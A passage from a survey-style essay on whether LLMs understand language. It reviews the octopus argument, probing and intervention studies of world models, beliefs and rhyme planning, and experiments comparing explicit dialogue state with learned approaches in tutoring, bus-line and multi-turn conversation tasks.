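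Wellyanto and colleagues separated imitation from understanding more cleanly, though on a small scale. They built an LLM system that impersonates one of them using ten years of that person's messages. A friend or colleague chatted with two partners about a shared problem, such as getting a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and had to decide which one was the author. When the system competed with friends pretending to be the author, interrogators chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed with the real author, they chose the author in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance. Still, the human impersonators understood the conversation and knew the author, and that did not make them better than the system at passing for their friend.

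So the evidence for understanding in an LLM has to come from elsewhere, such as the examination Turing described. Models of 2026 do very well at that kind of questioning. *Understanding Is a Process* recommends a series of tests to find where a system succeeds and fails in different dimensions of understanding. An examiner would learn more from these than from a single verdict of human or machine.

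### The octopus

Some researchers would not accept even an excellent examination result as evidence of understanding. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means, however well it talks. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. Someone who says "open the window" has a window in mind, but a corpus contains only the words.

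In their illustration, two people, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it excels at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

At first A notices nothing, because small talk follows patterns that the octopus has learned. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out. The octopus does not know what a coconut is and cannot build anything, but it can reply with something like "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say such things. A may accept that, but if so, A is the one making sense of the reply, much as the psychiatrist made sense of PARRY's. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks for help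 making a weapon. The octopus has seen no conversation like this and cannot help, which A realizes too late.

The story contains two arguments that are easy to confuse. The first is a prediction that a learner with only text will be found out when something new happens. The second is a claim of principle that even a learner who was never found out would have learned the form of the language but not its meaning.

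The prediction has not held up. A 2026 LLM can give usable advice on what to do about a bear when you have only sticks, such as backing away slowly and not running, and it can adapt the advice if you add that you have rope. Defenders of Bender and Koller can correctly reply that the LLM succeeds because it has read thousands of accounts of bears, while the octopus heard only two castaways. But Bender and Koller meant the octopus to stand for any learner limited to text, so the amount of text was not supposed to matter. The LLM can also handle combinations of bears, sticks and rope that nobody has written about.

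One reply to the principle is that text is not pure form. Bender and Koller imagine a learner that studies a great many computer programs without ever seeing what any of them does when it runs, and they say it could not learn to run one. Real collections of code, however, often contain tests that specify what a program should produce from a given input. Ordinary writing similarly includes exam questions with their answers and reports of what happened after somebody followed a recipe. Bender and Koller allow that a learner could get further if its data connected words to something beyond them, so the disagreement is partly about how much of that connection text already provides.

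In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill dispute the definition. They argue that much of a word's meaning comes from how its concept relates to other concepts, rather than from what the word refers to. Most people couldn't pick out a quark, but a physics student who can explain how quarks combine understands the word better than someone who can't. On this view, a learner could get much of a word's meaning from text, since many of these relations appear there. The view fits "quark" better than "bear", because someone who knew every relation between bears and other things but couldn't recognize a bear would not fully understand the word.

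The octopus also has less in common with current systems than it had in 2020. Bender and Koller limited their claim to learners trained only on form, and LLMs are now also trained on pictures and rewarded when programs they write pass tests. Whether this supplies the missing connection between language and the world depends on how much contact with the world one thinks meaning needs. Test results give a model some information about what its code does, but training on photographs of bears doesn't give it the experience of escaping from a real one.

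Turing's examiner and Bender and Koller's bear example both test how a fluent speaker handles something unrehearsed. Anyone who follows Weizenbaum in equating understanding with drawing valid conclusions can treat a good answer about the bear as direct evidence of understanding. For Bender and Koller, the same answer does not settle whether the system understands until somebody shows what the words are connected to inside it.

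## Whether systems trained on text come to represent beliefs, plans and the world

Nobody writes beliefs, plans or a description of the world into an LLM, but training might still produce them, since they would help the network predict the next word. If so, the performance-driven approach has achieved what the theory-driven side tried to build by hand. Otherwise, Cohen's complaint that such systems only imitate conversation still holds. Talking to an LLM can't settle the question, so researchers have started to examine what happens inside the network.

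### Reading and changing a network's activity

As a network processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every word, called activations. In a probing experiment, researchers record the activations at many points where they already know some fact, for instance whether a square on a game board is occupied. They then train a small separate program, the probe, to work out the fact from the numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the activations x by a table of weights W:

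> p(black, white or empty) = softmax(Wx)

Softmax turns the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If the probe's predictions are correct for cases outside its training set, the information was present in the network.

A probe can find information in a model's internal states that the model doesn't use. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, describe a model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict what it will print many steps later, though printing even numbers takes no planning. A powerful probe may also compute the information itself from traces of the input, so researchers run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison.

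Researchers can test a probe's interpretation by changing the activations partway through the computation and checking whether the output changes as it should if the interpretation is right. In a common version of this method, called intervention, they run the network on two texts and copy some activations from one run into the other. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses probes and interventions to distinguish two grades of evidence about whether a model plans its rhymes. A place in the network is "planning-compatible" if a probe can read the coming rhyme there much better than elsewhere, and "causally active" if replacing its activations switches the poem to another rhyme.

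### The Othello board

The best-known experiment of this kind used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc, which then changes color. Finding the legal moves from a list of the squares played so far therefore requires working out who owns each disc.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network only on lists of Othello moves, treating each square as a word in a vocabulary of 60. After training on 20 million random legal games, its top choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorization, they trained another copy without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

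They then tested whether probes could read the board from the network's activations. Linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong in every layer, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer had an error rate of 1.7% in the best layer, against about 26% for the untrained network. Next, they adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a change to one square, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 cases the network made 0.12 errors on average, whereas predictions that ignored the change would have contained 2.68. Another 1,000 boards could not arise in legal play, so they could not have appeared in the training games. For these, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

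*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that linear probes can recover the board from a network trained on Othello moves when they classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Researchers who look only for the categories a programmer would have chosen may therefore miss what a network has learned. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy.

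These results refute the strong claim that models trained on sequences can learn only surface correlations. Othello is a favorable case, though, because a few exact rules determine everything that can happen on the board.

### Maps with impossible streets

A network can choose legal moves without having a sound model of the game. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it has no information about the board.

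They proposed two stricter tests. The "compression" test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two sequences of moves that lead to the same situation. The "distinction" test checks whether it allows different continuations after sequences that lead to different situations.

They tried these tests on networks trained to give directions in Manhattan. Each training example, derived from records of taxi rides, contained a starting point, a destination and a series of turns such as "north, east". By the usual standards, one version, trained on shortest routes, had learned the map. It found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips, nearly all its turns were legal, and a probe could read the current intersection from its activations 91% of the time.

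The model did badly on the new tests. It treated two routes to the same intersection alike only 10% of the time, and it found only 20% of the continuations that should have distinguished two different situations. Vafa and colleagues also replaced some of its turns with random legal ones to simulate detours. The share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69% when they replaced 1% of the turns, and to 8% when they replaced 10%.

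A network trained on random routes through the city was much more robust, and still completed 97% of its trips when half the turns were replaced. It scored almost perfectly on the distinction test but passed the compression test only half the time. When the researchers reconstructed a map from its directions, some streets ran in impossible directions and others would have needed flyovers. Othello showed the same contrast. A network trained on random games did well on both tests, while one trained on championship games failed them and broke down as soon as the researchers forced an unusual move.

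This contrast matters for conversation because people don't talk at random. Like records of championship games and shortest routes, recorded conversations consist mostly of sensible choices and rarely show what would follow from an odd one. LLMs learn from a much larger and messier record than any of these networks did, including jokes, mistakes and arguments, which should help. Vafa and colleagues also tested LLMs on puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved all the fully specified puzzles, but it treated equivalent sets of clues alike only 21% of the time. The best model on that measure, a version of Qwen, did so 53% of the time. These models are old now, and the scores depend on a chosen cut-off below which a continuation counts as ruled out. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a test that needs no such cut-off and uses adversarial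 sequences, which are chosen to make a model fail.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested how a network applies its knowledge to a new question. They trained one on 10 million sequences of simulated planetary orbits until its predictions were almost perfect. They then trained it a little further to report the force on each planet, which Newton's law of gravitation gives from the masses and the distance. Its answers were poor, and when the researchers fitted formulas to them on five samples of solar systems, they got five different laws, none of which was Newton's. A comparison program given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law.

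"What Has a Foundation Model Found?" compares its network to Kepler, who could predict orbits very well before Newton explained them. Kepler did have a model of the solar system, though not the one that generalized best, so the result does not show that the network has no model at all. In the same paper's Othello experiments, networks often reconstructed the board wrongly, but the wrong board had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Training on prediction seems to lead a network to represent as much of the world as its predictions require. For a program that talks about trains, that amount depends on how varied the talk in its training data was.

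### Tests of false belief

The Toronto clerk needed a model of what the passenger knew as well as a model of the station. Psychologists call the ability to reason about other people's beliefs and wishes "theory of mind", and usually test it in children with a story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box while she is away. The child is then asked where Sally will look for it. A child who answers "in the box" has given the marble's actual location instead of the place where Sally thinks it is.

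LLMs began to pass false-belief tests in the early 2020s. Since the classic stories are all over the internet, Michal Kosinski had an assistant who did not know his hypothesis write 40 new ones. *Understanding Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, reports that GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-olds do. The review also describes Tomer Ullman's reply. In one standard story, somebody finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and forms a false belief about what is in it. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often still attributed a false belief to the person, as if it had matched the story to a familiar type.

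Later tests produced worse failures. Sclar and colleagues generated stories in which characters come, go, talk and move objects, and searched for ones that models tended to get wrong. GPT-4o got 9% of these right and Llama-3.1-70B got none. Because the stories were selected for difficulty, these scores measure how badly a model can fail rather than how often it does. Adults also sometimes fail altered versions of the standard tests, so such failures alone don't show that a system can't represent beliefs.

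*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) found that newer "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, were consistently less sensitive to changes in wording and plot. The models tested included GPT-5 and a version of Claude whose reasoning could be switched off. The researchers wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations, in case his own were in the training data. They attribute the result to a more dependable search for the right answer, not to a new kind of thinking about minds. Their conclusion concerns only behavior, because they follow Turing in treating a system that acts as if it had a skill as having that skill.

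Model size also seems to matter. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites a study by Trott and colleagues of 41 models whose weights anyone can download, in which larger models were more sensitive to what a story implies about what its characters know.

An October 2026 survey, *Agentic Large Language Models*, concludes that leading models match people on many of these tests but that simple changes to the format can still disrupt their performance. It adds that a model may correctly say what somebody believes and then fail to act accordingly. This second failing is more serious for conversation, where a system has to act on what it infers, as the Toronto clerk did when it noticed that the passenger lacked the platform number and supplied it.

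### How a model keeps track of who knows what

Test scores don't show whether a model represents beliefs or has learned the patterns of false-belief stories. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2024 experiment by Zhu and colleagues, who probed two fairly small models as they processed such stories. The probes could recover both what the character believed and what was actually true, so the networks did distinguish the two.

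Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out much of how Llama-3-70B tracks the beliefs of characters in very simple stories. In one, Bob fills a container with beer, Carla fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes her container holds, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it holds.

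The model first marks each character, container and drink according to whether it came first or second in the story. It stores the marks for a character and a container alongside the drink that goes with them. It then uses the marks of the character and container in the question to determine whether the first or second drink is meant. It retrieves the word itself only in later layers, by looking back at that drink's position. Prakash and colleagues call each such step a "lookback", which works like a cloakroom ticket that lets the attendant find a coat without knowing anything else about it.

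The evidence comes from copying activations between stories. In one story the answer is "coffee", the second drink mentioned, and in another it is "tea", the first drink mentioned. The researchers copied activations at the final position from the tea story into the coffee story. When they copied from a layer after the 56th, the model answered "tea", because it had already retrieved the word by then. When they copied from layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer", which is correct for neither story. But beer is the first drink in the coffee story, so the model should give that answer if the copied activations mean "the first drink". Each test used 80 cases that the model had already answered correctly, so the account describes how the model succeeds but doesn't explain its failures.

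If the story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, the model uses a further lookback to bring information about Carla into its processing of Bob. It derives what Bob believes from what he did and what he could see. The Toronto researchers would have recognized this principle, but they stored the result as a formula about the passenger. Prakash and colleagues found nothing so self-contained in the model.

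*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, November 2026) suggests that the mechanism may be less specific to reasoning about minds than it seemed. The paper compares three kinds of problem. In one, a character misses a change. In another, a scene changes after somebody photographs it, so the photograph shows the old arrangement. The third is a few lines of Python. After `b = a.copy()`, a later change to `a` leaves `b` as it was, while after `b = a` the same change shows up in `b` too. The code involves no minds, but all three problems require keeping an out-of-date record apart from the current state.

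Researchers measured the contribution of each of the 1,920 attention heads in a version of Qwen2.5. These heads carry information from one position in the text to another. One group, mostly in layers 29 to 35, responded to whether a record had become out of date, and a later group retrieved the answer. The heads that mattered for beliefs were largely the same ones that mattered for photographs (a correlation of 0.76) and for code (0.90).

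The researchers then took the typical change that an out-of-date photograph causes in the first group's activity and added it while the model read a story about beliefs. This pushed the model towards the out-of-date answer slightly more strongly than the change derived from beliefs did. The change derived from code was about three quarters as effective. Transfer was weaker in other directions. On code problems, the belief and photograph changes had less than 40% of the effect of the code change, so the three mechanisms overlap but are not identical.

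In people, one brain region responds much more to false beliefs than to false photographs, though some researchers dispute how specialized it is. Sahin and colleagues leave open the possibility that LLMs also have machinery specific to beliefs. Even if LLMs lack it, it isn't clear that theorists should object, because Cohen and Perrault's notation also handles false beliefs in a fairly general way, as propositions stored under somebody's name that need not match the program's own beliefs. The notation was a theory of minds because it linked beliefs to wanting and acting, and these experiments did not test that link.

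### Choosing a rhyme in advance

One might expect a network that produces one word at a time to improvise, and rhyming verse is a good way to test this. The network could write most of a line before selecting a rhyme, or select the rhyme first and write towards it.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, their employer. They trained a simpler stand-in for parts of the network, made of 30 million units called "features", many of which respond to a recognizable idea. When given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line.

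When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead of "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", so the words before the rhyme changed too. In a random sample of 25 poems, they inserted the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. They found evidence that the model chose a rhyme in advance in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their features missed some plans. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

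Hanna and Ameisen based a two-part definition of planning on this finding. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the network to produce that word later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes it to produce a context into which the word fits. They looked for both in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion weights. Their easiest task was to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" will follow. Only the largest model did this reliably. When they switched off the features for "accountant", that model became worse at choosing "an".

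In the harder case of rhyming couplets, changing the features that carried the rhyme at the end of the first line made the larger models switch to a new rhyme about 40% of the time, whereas they normally rhymed about 60% of the time. But the new second lines did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the old lines did. The researchers concluded that even their largest model seldom plans more than a word or so ahead, although planning improves with size.

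Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, disagree about model size. They averaged a model's activations over lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, multiplied the difference by 1.5, and added it at a single position near the end of the first line. This changed the rhyme in models with 1 billion or more weights, and often changed the words before it too. Gemma 2's line, for example, changed from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They also deleted the last word of each generated line, removed the first line of the couplet, and had the model fill in the missing word. All 23 models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance would predict.

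Neither result clearly shows a plan. A model that wrote a line without planning its ending and then chose the rhyme that fit best would also beat chance at refilling the gap. Changing the activations at the last word of the first line may only change what the model has to rhyme with. Hanna and Ameisen found that the Qwen models attend to that position near the end of the second line, so the change would produce a new rhyme without any earlier decision.

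The line break is therefore a better place to test for planning, and Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found almost no evidence of it there. He used four open models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. In the strictest test, he replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme, then had the model write the line. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. He treats this as a limit on the Anthropic finding, not a refutation, because his models were much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku and his tools much coarser. Together, the four studies suggest that large models sometimes choose a word several words ahead and write towards it, while small ones mostly don't.

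### Beliefs and intentions in Cohen and Levesque's sense

A representation that a probe can read and that affects the output is not necessarily a belief. In 2024 the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use as standards for deciding. The board inside the Othello network is accurate, and the interventions show that the network uses it. The Manhattan networks do well on accuracy but fail on coherence, since their answers about the same intersection change with the route the driver took to it. Sahin and colleagues' results only partly support uniformity. The word "belief" therefore seems to fit some of these representations better than others.

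A model that works out what the character Carla thinks is in her container is representing someone else's belief. Cohen and Levesque's logic also requires the agent to have beliefs of its own, because those determine when it may give up a goal.

The case for intentions is weaker still. The "rabbit" features resemble a goal, since the model has yet to write the word and shapes the line to reach it. But in Cohen and Levesque's logic a goal also has to survive failure. Lindsey and colleagues did not test this when they suppressed "rabbit", because they removed the goal. A proper test would leave the goal in place, force a few words into the line that make "rabbit" awkward, and check whether the model still finds a way to reach it. A switch to "habit" would not settle the matter, because the larger goal is to rhyme and an agent may drop a subgoal that has become hopeless. The researchers would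 also have to check inside the network whether it represented "rabbit" as hopeless or no longer represented it at all.

The Manhattan detours come closest to such a test. The network trained on random routes still reached its destination when its turns were repeatedly overridden, which looks like persistence. However, the destination was part of the input throughout, so the network never had to retain a goal. The same is true of an LLM agent that retries after a failed step while its instructions remain in the prompt.

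Eva also stores its goal as a formula and reads it at every step, so a theorist can't disqualify the LLM agent just because its goal is written down. The difference is that Eva's code enforces the rule for giving up a goal, and an LLM's prompt does not. Whether an LLM has intentions in Cohen and Levesque's sense therefore depends partly on how reliably it keeps pursuing its goal, and whether it does so for the right reasons.

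Training on text puts little pressure on a network to become reliable in this way. Hanna and Ameisen point out that the training program supplies the correct next word even when the network has predicted the wrong one, so the network never has to recover from its own poor planning. Reinforcement learning applies more pressure, because a model has to continue from its own attempts, including its mistakes. The leading models of 2026 have had a great deal of reinforcement learning, much more than the open models in most of these experiments.

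## Whether written-out plans and dialogue state improve results

Someone who needs a working system can ask which kind does the job better without settling whether a network has beliefs or plans. Few experiments have compared the two kinds on the same task. Theorists mostly showed that their programs could handle difficult examples, while builders of pattern programs mostly asked people how good the conversation seemed. Two useful exceptions, one in physics teaching and one on a telephone line for bus passengers, predate LLMs.

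### Two physics tutors

*When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?* (VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues, 2007) compared two programs that taught the same physics by typed conversation. Both began with a question, such as whether a light car or a massive truck feels the greater force in a head-on collision. (The forces are equal, but the car's motion changes more.) The student typed a short essay in response. The program checked it for the points a good answer needs and for common misconceptions, then discussed whatever was missing or wrong.

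Why2-Atlas combined knowledge-based and statistical methods to work out what the student had claimed in the essay. It then led the student through a line of reasoning one question at a time, using a simple planner that could skip a question whose purpose the student had already met. Why2-AutoTutor relied on latent semantic analysis, a statistical technique that gives each text a position in a space with many dimensions, where texts about similar things lie close together. If the student's words were close enough to an expected idea, the program counted that idea as expressed. Otherwise, it gave hints and eventually stated the idea itself. The technique ignores word order, so it gives "the truck hits the car" and "the car hits the truck" the same position.

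VanLehn and colleagues compared both programs with human tutors and with written text. Students in the main text group wrote an essay, read short passages on every mistake they might have made, and corrected their essay. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions that each group answered correctly afterward, adjusted for prior knowledge. The tests differed between columns, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

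| Group | Had taken college physics | Had not | Had not, with easier material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tutor | 77 | 66 | not tested |
| Why2-Atlas | 78 | 67 | 50 |
| Why2-AutoTutor | 76 | 63 | 47 |
| Text, with essays | 79 | 60 | 49 |
| Text only | not tested | not tested | 53 |

The overall differences within each column could all be due to chance. Why2-Atlas scored two to four points higher than Why2-AutoTutor each time, which is too small a difference to support a conclusion.

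This is decent evidence that a deeper analysis of the student's language brought no large benefit, but it can't rule out a moderate one. VanLehn and colleagues calculated that their first experiment had at least a 90% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation, which is a very big effect in education. Why2-Atlas was also still unfinished. It could analyze essays for only five of the ten problems, and for the other five it took every student through every discussion.

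Text did as well as any tutor, so one tutor had little room to beat another. Conversation mattered more when the material was too hard to learn alone. In a separate experiment, students without college physics worked on problems meant for people who had taken it, and those who talked with a human tutor beat the text group by 1.64 standard deviations. Neither program was part of that experiment. The closest comparison that includes them is among the weaker half of the students in the table's middle column, where the human tutor's students scored 62, those with Why2-Atlas 59, and those with Why2-AutoTutor or text 46. This is only weak evidence for Why2-Atlas, because it had just seven such students and they got the lowest marks of any group on an essay test.

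Both programs in the experiment also relied on the same hand-written account of physics. Physicists and a cognitive scientist had listed about five required points and five misconceptions for each problem. Why2-Atlas recognized answers to its own questions by looking for phrases. When a student typed "Same magnitudes but opposite directions", it picked out "same", ignored the rest, and asked about the directions. The experiment compared two ways of matching a student's words to the account, rather than theory with no theory, and found that the simpler one did about as well.

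### Bus times in Pittsburgh

The telephone experiment took place on the Pittsburgh bus information line, where callers ask when the next bus leaves. Carnegie Mellon University had run an automated system there since 2005, and for the Spoken Dialog Challenge of 2010 it invited other groups to build systems for the same callers. *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010*, by Black, Burger and colleagues, describes two rounds. In the first, speech researchers telephoned each system and acted out scenarios, such as getting to the airport by 10:45. In the second, three systems took turns answering the public in July and August. A fourth system, a graduate student's class project, had dropped out after connection problems and poor results.

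A call counted as successful if the system gave the right bus times or correctly said that there was no bus. The word error rate, in the last two columns, measures how much the recognizer's output differed from what the caller said, so lower is better.

| System | Success, researchers (%) | Success, public (%) | Word errors, researchers (%) | Word errors, public (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.9 | 60.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
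| 3 | 89.4 | 64.6 | 27.9 | 42.5 |
| 4 | 74.6 | 71.9 | 27.5 | 35.7 |

System 3 scored by far the highest with researchers, but its score fell 25 points with real passengers. System 4 fell by less than three points and scored highest with passengers. Each system took several hundred calls, so System 4's lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

The organizers did not reveal who had built which system. However, Williams's *An Empirical Evaluation of a Statistical Dialog System in Public Use* reports that AT&T's entry had the highest success rate with real callers and received 742 calls, the same number as System 4. The system followed a hand-written script that asked for the route, then the starting point, then the destination. At each question, it could recognize only answers to that question and a few commands like "start over". But it also kept a probability for each possible answer, as the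 statistical dialogue managers did.

The rigid script seems to have helped most. Black and colleagues attributed much of the variation in success with the public to recognition errors, and suggested that System 4 had fewer of them because it directed its callers more. People tend to answer narrow questions with short answers that a recognizer can handle. Researchers may have needed less direction, since with them Systems 3 and 4 had almost the same error rate and System 3 succeeded more often. With the public, the structure seems to have improved results by limiting what callers would say rather than by working out what they wanted.

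Keeping probabilities helped less than Williams had hoped. He compared the system's most probable answer with the recognizer's first guess on all 4,085 replies to its four kinds of question. Keeping probabilities raised accuracy from 50.6% to 52.6% for bus routes and from 71.7% to 80.3% for dates, but lowered it from 59.3% to 55.7% for places and from 51.0% to 40.1% for times. Since callers named places far more often than dates, the system's most probable answer was correct slightly less often overall, 2,247 times against 2,299 for the recognizer's first guess.

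Williams traced the losses to specific errors in the system's estimates. The system needed a starting probability for every place, and he had set these in proportion to the number of bus stops that each place name covered. "Downtown" covered 17 stops and "airport" covered one, so the system initially treated the airport as a very unlikely destination, even though many callers wanted to go there. He could have used records of earlier calls but chose to see whether he could manage without them. The part of the system that scored the recognizer's second and third guesses also had a programming error. Laboratory studies had shown gains from the same method, so it seems to work when its estimates match callers' behavior.

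Black and colleagues worried that their yes-or-no measure of success might not distinguish a merely correct answer from a helpful one. If someone asks whether a bus goes from where they are to the airport, "No" may be strictly correct, while "No, but there is a stop two blocks away where you can take the 28X" is far more useful. Theorists had designed the Toronto clerk to volunteer this sort of information, so a contest scored this way could not show their approach at its best.

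### Requests that arrive in pieces

LLMs changed the comparison because a single model could now do well at nearly any task described fully in one message. But people often start with a vague request and add details as they go, and systems with a dialogue state are built to collect those details.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much worse LLMs perform when an instruction is spread over several messages. They split up 600 instructions from existing tests in six areas, including writing code, querying databases and solving school mathematics problems. In one of the originals, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long it will take him to have 60. The split version opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later messages add that he makes 20 an hour, that he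 wants 60, and finally that some melt. A model that answers before the last message will arrive at three hours. The right answer is five, since 8 of each hour's 20 snowballs melt.

A second LLM played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The conversation ended when the model answered correctly or the user had no more to tell, so the model could try several times. Even so, the 15 models did 39% worse on average than when they received the whole instruction at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models then available, wrote correct commands for software tools 98% of the time from a full request and 36% of the time from pieces. Given all the pieces as a list in one message, the models kept 95% of their original performance. The drop therefore came mainly from spreading the information over a conversation, not from splitting it into pieces.

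Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times, which let them separate how good a model can be from how dependable it is. They defined

> aptitude = the 90th percentile of the scores
>
> unreliability = the 90th percentile − the 10th percentile

If one assistant scores 60 out of 100 on every run and another scores 100 on six runs and 0 on four, both average 60. But unreliability, the gap between good and bad runs, is 0 for the first and 100 for the second, which matters to anyone relying on the answer. Spreading a request over several turns lowered aptitude by only 16% but more than doubled unreliability. The gap between good and bad runs of the same conversation averaged about 50 points. Reducing the randomness in the models' word choice helped a lot with single messages but very little with conversations.

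The models mostly went wrong by answering too early. They guessed missing details, proposed a complete solution, and kept it when new facts arrived. The two models that wrote out their reasoning before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better. Their replies were a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions, which the model could later confuse with what the user had said.

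The theorist's remedy would be to write down what the user has settled and keep it separate from what the system has merely assumed. Laban and colleagues tried something close to the first half of this. In one version the user's messages repeated everything said so far at every turn. In another, a final message restated it all once. The scores are averages over four of the six tasks:

| How the model received the request | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
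|---|---|---|
| Full instruction at once | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces at once, as a list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then a full restatement | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Restating the facts at the end of a conversation helps, but GPT-4o still does 14 points worse that way than with the list alone. The model's last message contains the same facts in both cases, but after a conversation its context also includes its own earlier attempts, many of them wrong. This suggests that a record of what the user has settled would help more if it replaced the transcript than if it were added to it. Laban and colleagues concluded instead that software wrapped around an LLM could do only so much, and that LLM developers should train their models to handle conversation.

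The simulated user differed from real users in ways that could make the problem look either worse or milder than it is. Few people split a request into five or six neat parts, though in a smaller experiment two parts were enough to cause the problem. But the simulated user always eventually supplied everything the model needed, and it never went off topic or changed its request.

All 15 models are old by the standards of 2026, but newer models still have the problem. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's group tested newer models in early 2026 and found that the average loss had shrunk only from 39% to 33%, though some models lost just 10% to 20% on Python programming. In September, *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) reported losses for five models, from 0.137 for Luna to 0.224 for Qwen on a scale from 0 to 1. These are absolute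 differences, so they should be compared with the absolute drop of 25 points out of 100 for Laban and colleagues' models. The models that did best with a full instruction were not necessarily the ones that lost least.

Giving a model documents to consult doesn't remove the loss either. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested several ways of searching for relevant text, and all of them did worse on average when the question arrived in pieces, partly because searching with a fragment of a question finds different documents from searching with the whole question.

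Real conversations show a similar decline. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses 238 exchanges that began with a patient's question and continued with follow-ups. GPT-5's answers averaged 75.2 out of 100 on the opening question and 59.0 two turns later, and Claude Haiku's fell from 72.3 to 47.3. This comparison is less controlled than Laban's, because each turn brings a new question and the later ones may be harder, but the questions came from real patients.

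Researchers disagree about the cause, and they split fairly closely along the old division. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models can do these tasks but misjudge what the user intends. They report that a remedy based on this diagnosis significantly reduced the loss in a range of LLMs. Allen and Perrault would have called the problem a failure of plan recognition.

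*Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) trains models to handle requests that arrive in pieces, without modelling intentions. The same model serves as teacher and student. The teacher receives the whole request in one message, the student receives it in pieces, and training moves the student's answers toward the teacher's. After training, models with 3 to 14 billion weights reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance, with no written dialogue state and no stronger model to learn from.

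This is the best result so far on the learned side, and much better than the result from repeating the user's words. But the models were small and could still improve by copying a fairly weak teacher. How much the method weakens the case for explicit state depends on whether it works as well on the largest models and on conversations unlike those in training. It already shows that a learned system can keep track of a request without a component built to store it.

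### An LLM that explains a planner's output

An LLM can also handle the conversation while a separate planner does the planning. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, built a system in which people plan a parent's afternoon that is too short for every activity. For example, the activities might be shopping, cooking dinner and taking the children to a match, with dinner and the match clashing. The planner finds every smallest set of goals that can't be achieved together, here dinner and the match. It also finds every smallest set of goals whose removal would solve the problem, here dinner alone or the match alone. It can use these sets to answer questions like "Why isn't dinner in the plan?" and "What would I have to give up to cook?"

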